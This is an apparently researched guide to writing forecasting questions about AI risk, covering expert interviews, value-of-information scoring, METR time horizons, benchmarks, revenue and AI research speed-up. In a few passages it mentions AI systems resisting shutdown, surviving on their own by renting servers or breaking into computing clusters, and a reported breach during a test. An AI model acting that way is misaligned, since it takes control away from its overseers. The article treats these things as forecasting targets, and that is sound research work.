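Most of that score came from one person, for whom the question reached 25% of the maximum. This forecaster gave the lockout a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of the total risk this person saw was therefore in futures where the lockout happens. The other seven raters' scores average about 0.5%. Leaving out this forecaster's answer would reduce the interview questions' advantage from nine times to roughly six. The question about a million deaths had the highest score overall, also because of one person's strong opinion.

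The unusual answer isn't necessarily wrong, and the researchers kept such answers in their averages because one outlier in a group of eight may represent a real school of thought. But in the quick round, the same forecaster had scored the lockout question at 1.8% and the pathogen question at 43%. In the main survey, the forecaster gave the pathogen question 1.2%. Between the two rounds, the criteria had changed for the pathogen question but not for the lockout question.

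Others changed their minds as well. For the questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between scores in the quick round and the main survey was 0.03, or almost no relationship. Everyone who rated deep-learning revenue in the quick round scored it zero, but it came second in the main survey. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, but probably because one forecaster gave the million-deaths question a very high score both times. The quick round was supposed to find the best questions but did so unreliably, so some of the 62 that never reached the main survey may well be better than the ones that did. That unreliability does make the comparison with the platforms somewhat fairer, because the researchers had chosen most of the interview questions for their high scores in the quick round.

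The experts had little time to rate questions, so in the first round the researchers asked five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well to stand in for them. On the questions resolving by 2030, these proxies' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the scores the experts later gave. The proxies' favourite, deep-learning revenue, came fourth out of seven in the experts' scores. The question about AI purchasing came second, although the researchers had drawn it at random from the bottom half of both groups' lists to check whether the filter worked. The proxies did better on the questions with later resolution dates, but if people who talk to the experts regularly can be this wrong, a team shouldn't guess what its experts would find informative.

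The choice of participants also limits the results. The researchers had hoped to interview people with short and long timelines and with high and low estimates of the risk. They found the experts through their funder, their own contacts and further recommendations, and 13 of the 21 put the risk of extinction above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. In the institute's earlier tournament on threats to humanity, the median expert had said 3%. The raters were not typical either, and there were so few of them that no difference between any two questions in the main survey was statistically significant. Different raters could easily have ranked the questions in the table in another order.

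The method also takes a lot of work. Besides the interviews and the eight writers' work, rating 13 questions at 20 minutes each takes each rater more than four hours. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards, and the researchers ended up letting them choose whether to rate three or six questions each.

### What each side wanted to know

On average, the worried experts gave extinction a 17% chance and the superforecasters 0.25%. But both groups ranked the lockout question first among those resolving by 2030, and both found the shutdown of a power-seeking system fairly informative. Otherwise, the superforecasters tended to prefer questions about visible harm, while the experts also wanted questions about whether alignment was working.

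They disagreed most about the question of whether, by 2070, there would still be no AI system that was both generally capable and aligned. It was the experts' top question, at almost 15% of the maximum. A yes would have raised the experts' estimate of the risk by about half but lowered the superforecasters' by about a fifth. This is probably because the question resolves yes both if capable AI exists but nobody has managed to align it and if capable AI has never arrived. The superforecasters may have been thinking mostly of the second case, which is safer. A writer could avoid this by asking separately whether capable AI exists and, if it does, whether it is aligned.

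The experts also rated a platform question, on whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040, above all but two of the interview questions they saw, but the superforecasters thought it nearly worthless. The finding that interview questions are nine times as informative is based only on the superforecasters' ratings. The experts rated too few platform questions for us to tell whether they would have agreed.

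A question's resolution date also mattered more to the experts than to the superforecasters. The experts' average score was 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for later ones (p = .043), while the superforecasters' averages hardly differed. For someone who shares the experts' views, the most informative answers will mostly come too late to help with decisions this decade.

### Looking for questions that would settle the dispute

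Before they took the main survey, the eight superforecasters had all spent two months arguing about AI risk in a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues organised it after the institute's earlier tournament, in which four months of discussion had barely moved either side, despite incentives to share the best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

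This time the participants had more time for a single subject. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, writing forecasts and talking on video calls, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

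Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. The participants also didn't find a near-term event that would end it. Their best candidate, the METR question about AI models surviving on their own, would remove only about 5% of the disagreement in expectation. It appealed to the sceptics because they distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would take a real demonstration seriously, and to the worried participants because several more years without one would reassure them.

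Even this question left one requirement unclear. On the website LessWrong, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what the requirement to avoid shutdown meant. It could mean renting servers from several companies so that copies survive when one goes down, or breaking into secure computing clusters, which is far harder.

As in the interview study, the two sides mostly cared about different things. The worried group's best questions were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, which come up constantly in public debates about AI, were weak indicators for both groups. But the superforecasters ranked deep-learning revenue second a few months later, which is one more reason not to rely heavily on any single ranking.

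The two groups disagreed less about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. A question that resolves in 2030 can provide little evidence about which date is closer to the truth.

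The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find one question that would bring them together, since if it existed they would already disagree less. The imaginary Alice and Bob are an exception. Learning whether AGI arrives would do much to reconcile them, because they have opposite expectations about it and Bob's view of doom depends on it. The real participants didn't find an event before 2030 with both properties. People looking for a question to settle an argument could start by listing near-term events to which the two sides give very different probabilities, then ask which of them would change anyone's mind about U.

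### A version for one day

McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews and only one or two finished questions from each. On that basis, three people could try a reduced version in a day, if they have booked four interviewees who disagree about U and two outside raters:

| Time | Task |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Agree on the wording of U and on two dates. Pick two popular platform questions for comparison. |
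| 9:30 | Hold four 45-minute interviews, two at a time. |
| 11:15 | Complete the notes and calculate the VOI of each idea from the interviewee's own numbers. |
| 12:00 | Choose one idea from each interview. |
| 13:00 | Write four questions. Each interviewer checks the draft against the notes. |
| 15:00 | Send all six questions to the interviewees and the outside raters, who spend ten minutes on each. |
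| 16:00 | Calculate VOI separately for every rater and compare the results. |

In each interview, the team should ask for both P(C) and P(U|C) for the best two or three ideas, not just the favourite. Ten minutes of brainstorming for each date is enough, which leaves about five for the probabilities. It is best to finish the notes within the hour, while the interviewer still remembers what the expert meant.

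Taking one idea from every interview, even if another interviewee's second choice has a higher VOI, protects against the kind of early filtering that worked badly in the study. If an expert can't rate the questions that afternoon, waiting a day for the answers is better than having a colleague guess them.

Six raters are too few for a reliable ranking. The team can test the ranking by leaving out one person's ratings at a time and seeing whether the top question changes. If it does, they should ask that person to explain their ratings before dropping any questions. An odd-looking rating may come from a misread criterion, or from a path to U that nobody else had considered.

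## Choosing what to measure

An expert's idea can become a forecasting question only if it is tied to something that people will observe and record. The imaginary forecaster who wants to know whether AI will do nearly all AI research by the end of 2028 might use AI's contribution to that research in 2027 as an indicator. She could measure this with test scores, companies' revenue, the share of code that AI writes, or an outside estimate of how much faster research has become. Her choice affects whether she gets an answer and what she can learn from it.

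Four tests help with the choice:

- Does the measure move with the development she cares about?
- Will it still have room to move at the deadline?
- Will someone publish it?
- Can an interested party shift it cheaply?

None of the usual measures of AI progress passes all four comfortably.

| Measure | What it tracks | Who publishes it, and when | How it stops tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Skill on a fixed set of problems | Developers at each release; test makers irregularly | Models reach the ceiling, or developers train for the test |
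| Time horizon | Difficulty of the software tasks AI can finish | METR, irregularly | Models outrun the longest tasks |
| Revenue | What customers will pay for | Private companies when they choose; listed ones on a schedule | Prices fall, or the definition changes |
| Share of work done with AI | How far AI has entered a job | Companies and surveys, irregularly | Output grows without becoming more useful |
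| Computing power | Investment in AI systems | Mostly outside researchers, as estimates | Better methods achieve more with less |
| Incident counts | Harms and near misses that become known | Companies, regulators and journalists, as cases emerge | Reporting habits change |
| Research speed-up | Whether AI is accelerating its own development | Companies and invited assessors, occasionally | The company withholds the evidence |

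### Benchmarks and saturation

Benchmark scores are the easiest of these to find, but most benchmarks are informative for only a short time. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and an excellent one both score 100%, so a benchmark can compare models only while their scores fall in between.

Scores often follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. On a logistic curve, a standard version of this shape, an improvement that raises one model's score from 50% to 73% would raise another's from 95% to only 98%. A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen fast. During 2025, the top score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, rose from 24.5% to 72.6%, and the top score on Cybench, which uses problems from cybersecurity competitions, rose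 from 35% to 82%. If a forecaster had written a question in January 2025 about scores on either test at the end of 2027, those scores would have had little room left to rise after one year.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark may also be below 100%. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 problems in real software, and Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of flawed problems at 5 to 10%. The answer to a question about whether a model will score 97% might therefore depend on those flaws. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems, the starting code scores 0 and human experts score 1. The theoretical maximum averages 1.82 across the seven problems, yet some people forecast higher scores. Writers should look up or calculate the maximum before they choose a range of answers.

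One way round saturation is to combine many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

When models saturate an easy test, harder tests can still separate them, and the common scale connects the easy and hard tests. But the index reflects only the skills its benchmarks test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Developers have deliberately trained models for such tasks, and progress may not have sped up elsewhere.

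That training is also the easiest way to shift a score. According to Epoch AI, some people's job is to raise results on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. Scores on an obscure test, by contrast, can stay flat because nobody is trying to raise them.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon expresses ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

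1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.
2. It runs each model six times on every task, with a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that models process. Reviewers check whether any model succeeded by cheating.
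3. It fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the point where the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Suppose h is 8 hours and b is 0.6. The model reaches 80% success when 0.6 × log₂(8 / t) = 1.386, which gives a t of about 1.6 hours. The same model therefore has a horizon of 8 hours if the question uses 50% reliability and about 1.6 hours if it uses 80%.

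A horizon of 8 hours refers to how long the tasks take people. The AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and the people it times start without prior context, as a new contractor would. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the AI can do whatever an experienced employee does in a day.

### When models outrun the tasks

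Wijk and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that OpenAI's o3 model had reached around 110 minutes. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, another year of growth would bring the horizon to about 130 hours at the old pace or 400 at the new one.

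METR's earlier task set had too few very long tasks to measure the most capable models precisely, and METR more often had to guess how long those tasks would take a person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a time horizon estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

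METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page on 8 May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In September, the 8 May entry was still the latest in the page's update log, and the page listed three recent models without giving their horizons. METR tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. The answer to a question about the longest published horizon therefore depends partly on which models METR has had time to measure.

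Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), the update of 20 November, added much longer tasks. Extending the task set again will be expensive, because to time one person on a 400-hour task, METR would have to pay for ten weeks of work, and some attempts would fail.

METR also added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have plenty of room to improve on this task, which might be closer to real research than another programming test. However, a forecasting question about it would depend on METR repeating the exercise and its staff applying the same standard.

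The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the times humans took to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the typical difference between two people, could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A question about the doubling time avoids much of this uncertainty, provided it states which models and dates to include.

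Even then, equal multiples may not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon may also be a poor measure of performance on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated those figures from index scores, and the conversion could account for some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 33. A forecaster who cares about real research should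 hesitate to use the horizon alone.

### What to fix when a question uses a benchmark

Take the question "What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have published by 31 December 2027?" The figure to beat is about one working week. The writer still has to settle at least these points:

| Detail | A reasonable choice | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The task set of 20 November 2026 | A new set changes the scores of old models |
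| Who runs it | METR only | A developer announces its own, higher figure |
| Tools and spending | METR's usual set-up and token limit | Someone gets a record by spending far more |
| Attempts | Average success over all of METR's runs | People count a task as solved if any attempt works |
| Models | Models the public can use by the deadline | A result for an internal model causes a dispute |

Published measurements are often revised. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models with earlier scores, and those horizons shifted somewhat (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. The writer should therefore say whether the question resolves on the figure METR first published or the one on its page at the deadline.

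The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The number of runs can also change over time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists about eight runs per task, while METR's page now lists six. This difference wouldn't bias an average, but it would affect a score based on the best attempt.

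Some scores in the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed were incomplete or late. The final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems and came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, although untested models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have done better. The OSWorld result changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written its review. The survey's organisers first gave 55% as the current best score on SWE-bench Verified, then updated their figures a few weeks later because o3 had reached 71.7%. Some people had already based their forecasts on the old figure.

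### Revenue, work, computing power and incidents

Revenue avoids several of these problems because it has no practical ceiling over a few years and rises only when customers spend more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But price competition can hold revenue down even as AI becomes more useful, and a company can sell a lot of AI without automating any research.

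The definition needs care too. Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, it rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later. If growth was steady, the revenue they actually received during 2025 was

(30.4 − 6.4) / ln(30.4 / 6.4) ≈ $15.4 billion

A question that says only "2025 revenue" could therefore have two answers, one twice the other. Revenue figures for private companies come from announcements and leaks. Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 should make its revenue easier to check, because listed companies have to publish accounts. But published accounts may still leave out the figure a question needs, such as how much of Google's revenue comes from models that Google DeepMind trained.

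The share of work done with AI is closer to what the imaginary forecaster cares about, but it is harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job and AI may write longer code. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that it would still mean each researcher's effective output had at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A company could also raise this number easily by encouraging staff to merge more code.

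Surveys of staff have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that an employee survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. In another set of self-reports from Anthropic, the median heavy user claimed that their productivity had doubled. wunan (*wunan's Shortform*) doubts these reports because an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

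*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines automation across the whole economy by how many fewer hours people would need to work to produce the same output as in 2023. By a similar comparison, it estimates that 95% of the secretarial work of 1960 is now automated. The definition is sensible, but nobody publishes the number, and resolving such a question might take a small research project, according to the list.

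Another question on the same list is how many arithmetic operations the largest AI training run will have used by various dates, with the answer taken from a panel's best estimate. Computing power is expensive, so a developer can't cheaply inflate the real amount used. But computing power is an input, and better methods can produce a stronger model from the same amount. The list therefore also includes a question on how much less computing a fixed result needs as methods improve. If a score that took 8,000 units of computing in 2023 takes 1,000 in 2030, the requirement has halved log₂(8,000 / 1,000) = 3 times.

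Public counts of incidents can rise while the true number falls, or the reverse. Suppose a developer has 40 serious incidents one year and discloses 10% of them, then has 20 the next year and discloses half. The public count rises from 4 to 10 although the true number has halved. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, links to an OpenAI report on a breach of the company's own research infrastructure during a test in July 2026. If OpenAI had not disclosed the breach, outsiders might never have heard of it. Questions about events that outsiders would notice, such as an AI system breaking into another organisation, depend less on what developers choose to disclose.

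### The speed-up of AI research

The measure closest to the imaginary forecaster's concern is how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2026 METR tried to estimate this at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

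METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other developers' models gave 1.4.

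The choice of models also matters here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation is much harder to defend once unreleased models are included. When dprkay redrew the graph, a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted well.

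"Twice as fast" can also describe different things. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Suppose the two used to contribute equally to progress. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, methods must be improving three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, tripling the pace with no extra compute requires 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 now that the easier discoveries are gone. The answer to a question about "the AI speed-up at Anthropic" could therefore be 2, 3 or 10, depending on whether it measures overall progress, methods or effective labour.

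### When the best evidence is secret

Most of the evidence behind METR's conclusion is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, and if so, such evidence will probably stay private, because the data that would best show how AI research is accelerating are also valuable to competitors.

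A question about the true speed-up at Anthropic in 2027 might never resolve. The forecaster can allow for this by multiplying a question's VOI by the chance that she gets an answer. If the answer would be worth 0.125 bits but has only a 30% chance of becoming public, the question is worth about 0.038 bits. A public index worth 0.050 bits with a 95% chance of publication would be slightly better, at about 0.048 bits. This calculation assumes that she learns nothing if no answer is published. If she thinks companies are more likely to hide alarming results, a failure to publish is some evidence that the results were alarming.

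She could instead ask what Anthropic will announce. The company's safety policy has a threshold that is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI-driven progress at twice the earlier rate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research below a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, that the company called a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

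In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company seemed to have crossed it already. A question about whether Anthropic will say it has met the threshold would be easy to resolve. But a yes wouldn't establish that progress had already doubled, because expected progress counts as well as observed progress. The company also has considerable freedom over when to announce it.

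Categories that companies define can also disappear. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk level for persuasion, meaning AI's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI removed the category from its framework that April, so the question had no answer.

### Outside assessments and required disclosures

Outside assessments reduce dependence on a company's own account. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk even where it couldn't show the evidence, and could say whether its findings relied on redacted material. A question about the central estimate in METR's next assessment therefore has a good chance of being answered, if there is one. METR takes no payment for this work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic invited it, and companies can stop inviting assessors. Access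 doesn't remove all doubt either, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together.

Required disclosures would be harder for a company to withdraw. Anthropic's filing is one example, since companies that sell shares to the public have to describe the risks they face. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena the company, which could reveal more, though perhaps only once and partly in private. Forecasters would benefit more from a rule requiring companies to report a few defined numbers regularly than from a single large release. The rules would have to specify, for example, whether "code written by AI" includes code that a person later edited, and which figures a company may withhold.

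Where no such duty exists, a panel of experts can estimate the hidden quantity, though this has its own problems. The writer can also ask whether METR or a similar group will publish another assessment of research acceleration at a leading developer by the end of 2027. That question is easy to resolve, and its forecast gives a first estimate of how likely a question about the speed-up is to get an answer.

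## Setting thresholds, deadlines and answer formats

After choosing a measure, a question writer has to decide what number counts as a yes, when the question ends and what kind of answer forecasters will give. Dai and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical questions that different language models had written about the same ultimate question. When both questions in a pair had a numerical threshold, the thresholds differed 84% of the time, and 24% of the pairs resolved differently.

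### The limit on a yes-or-no question

Because VOI is the same in both directions, it can't be more than the forecaster's uncertainty about C. The most a yes-or-no question can tell her is therefore its own entropy, H(P(C)):

| P(C) | 2% or 98% | 5% or 95% | 10% or 90% | 25% or 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible VOI (bits) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Most questions fall well short of this limit. The imaginary forecaster gave the layoffs a 2% chance, and the question's VOI was 0.020 bits. Even if layoffs would make her certain of U, instead of 95% sure, the VOI would be only 0.027 bits, because she thinks that if U happens, it will probably happen without layoffs.

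A question can have even odds and still be uninformative. For example, the last digit of next year's record score is about equally likely to be odd or even, but the answer has no bearing on whether AI can do AI research, so the question's VOI is zero. This matters when people adjust thresholds to make an outcome less certain. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to write questions that a reasonable forecaster would put between 5% and 95%, and to be willing to change the numbers to do so, even if that compromises the original idea somewhat. This is sensible for testing forecasters, but someone who cares about U should check that the new threshold still matters to it.

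Parallel's guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists badly chosen numbers as a common failure. One of its examples is whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020, although thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been interesting. Another is when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs. The answer could be very different for 99.999%, because a single odd occupation might remain unautomated for years for reasons that have little to do with AI progress.

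### Placing a threshold from a trend

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 2% to 10% in the past year. If it gains another 8 percentage points, it will reach 18% next year. But if it follows a logistic curve, its log-odds will rise by the same amount each year, which means multiplying the odds by a constant:

- Odds a year ago: 2/98 = 0.0204
- Odds now: 10/90 = 0.111, or 5.44 times as high
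- Odds next year: 0.111 × 5.44 = 0.605
- Score next year: 0.605 / 1.605 = about 38%

Multiplying the score itself by five would give 50% next year and an impossible 250% the year after.

Say the forecaster thinks the straight line and the log-odds trend are equally likely to be right, and her ultimate question is which one is. She doesn't expect the score to land exactly on either. If the line is right, she gives about two chances in three to a score between 12% and 27%, and if the log-odds trend is right, to one between 27% and 50%. (The calculation uses a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5.) She can then compare a ladder of thresholds:

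| Score above | Chance if the line is right | Chance if the log-odds trend is right | VOI (bits) | What the answer would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 83% | over 99% | 0.09 | A no: progress has slowed sharply |
| 18% | 50% | 98% | 0.25 | A no: the log-odds trend is probably wrong |
| 27% | 15% | 84% | 0.38 | Either answer favours one trend |
| 38% | 2% | 49% | 0.25 | A yes: the line is probably wrong |
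| 60% | under 0.1% | 3% | 0.02 | A yes: both trends were too slow |

The best threshold is 27%, roughly midway between the two predictions. Either answer would make her about 85% sure of one trend or the other. If the threshold were exactly where a trend points, such as 38%, people who believe in that trend would consider yes and no about equally likely, so a no would be very weak evidence against it.

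The 60% rung is nearly useless for choosing between these two trends, but a ladder should have at least one rung beyond what most people expect. In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the true figure. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was too low because it relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was high enough that every rung of a ladder stopping at $20 billion would have resolved yes. Thresholds can also go out of date long before the deadline. On 14 January, Cotra published forecasts for the end of 2026, and by February the ones about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

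The starting value needs as much care as the trend. The survey first listed the best score on FrontierMath as 2%, then as 24% once o3's result was included. A 10% threshold based on the first figure would have produced a question that was already settled.

The median forecast for that test was 40% and the final score was 40.7%. Less than one percentage point would have decided a yes-or-no question with a threshold of 40%, even though that threshold would have seemed ideal. A forecaster who expected 39% would have been on the wrong side, along with one who expected 5%.

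The S-curve can also mislead when a test's ceiling is below 100%. Some forecasters expected SWE-bench Verified scores to climb quickly because the scores had reached the steep part of the curve. The median forecast was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. In Epoch AI's own runs, only 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by any model. A writer who extends an S-curve should therefore calculate the odds relative to the highest realistic score rather than to 100%.

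### The first reliable sign

A threshold can be a number or the stage an event must reach before it counts. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether any would be returned by 31 December. Dai and colleagues used language models to generate indicator questions for this event. One from Claude Opus 4.6 was whether French police would publicly identify or arrest a suspect by 15 November. One from DeepSeek-V3.1 was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged by then.

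On 25 October the authorities announced two arrests, and the market price rose from about 24% to 43%. Formal charges followed four days later. The market's update was 0.135 bits when the first question resolved but only 0.002 when the second did, because traders had already responded to the news.

Someone who had heard nothing since the theft would have learned about as much from the charges as from the arrests. But the stricter question resolved too late for anyone to learn much from it. A writer should therefore also consider what people will already know by the time the question resolves.

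Earlier signs, however, may mean less. Another market asked whether the South Korean pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025. Four models' questions resolved on 12 November, when news of the group's return produced an update of 0.502 bits, while three that required new group activities, concert plans or a performance that month scored almost nothing. But one of the four would have counted nearly any public activity as a group, even a social-media post, so it could easily have resolved on something trivial. Many of GPT-5.4's high-scoring questions were about announcements or stated intentions, and knowing the answers to its questions improved other models' forecasts less than knowing the answers to Claude Opus 4.6's.

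A question about AI usually works best if it resolves on the first sign that is hard to fake or reverse. For the replication question, a developer's own claim that its agents can reproduce a year's leading papers would come early but prove little. Publication in a journal might come a year after most interested people had read the results. The first full report from an independent tester is a reasonable compromise. Similarly, a question about whether a country will adopt a strict AI law could resolve on the final vote instead of the day the law takes effect.

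### Comparing answer formats

| Format | Most it can tell | What forecasters provide | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | One probability | Very easy |
| Multiple choice | 3 bits with eight options | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | Easy, but simple rules ignore near misses |
| Number | No fixed limit | A distribution, often as several percentiles | Harder to explain |
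| Date | No fixed limit | A distribution, and the chance of no event by the last date | May have to wait for many years |

The answer to a question with n options provides at most log₂ n bits of information on average, and only if every option is equally likely. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* has eight bands, from below 155 to 185 or more, so its limit is 3 bits. At one point, traders gave 29% to the band from 170 to 175 and 1.8% to the lowest, and the probabilities across all eight bands had an entropy of about 2.6 bits. As with yes-or-no questions, the answer could reveal at most this much about anything else, and it may reveal far less.

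In the benchmark example, the forecaster would gain just under 0.5 bits of information about which trend is right from learning the exact score. She would gain 0.47 bits from learning which of the six bands between and beyond the thresholds it fell in, and 0.38 from the 27% threshold alone. So one well-placed yes-or-no question provides about three quarters of the information in the exact score, with much less effort. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a forecasting test based on a simulated world, uses matching questions in both formats, where forecasters give either the probability that a civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount or five percentiles for the amount itself.

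The main advantage of asking for a number is that it protects the writer against a badly placed threshold. With a threshold of 60%, the forecaster would have got 0.02 bits instead of 0.38. A number also shows how far off people were. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the 2023 results on two benchmarks fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the author's forecasts. Progress was slightly overestimated on the first and underestimated on the second, but neither result was a surprise. A yes-or-no question would have shown only which side of the threshold each score was on.

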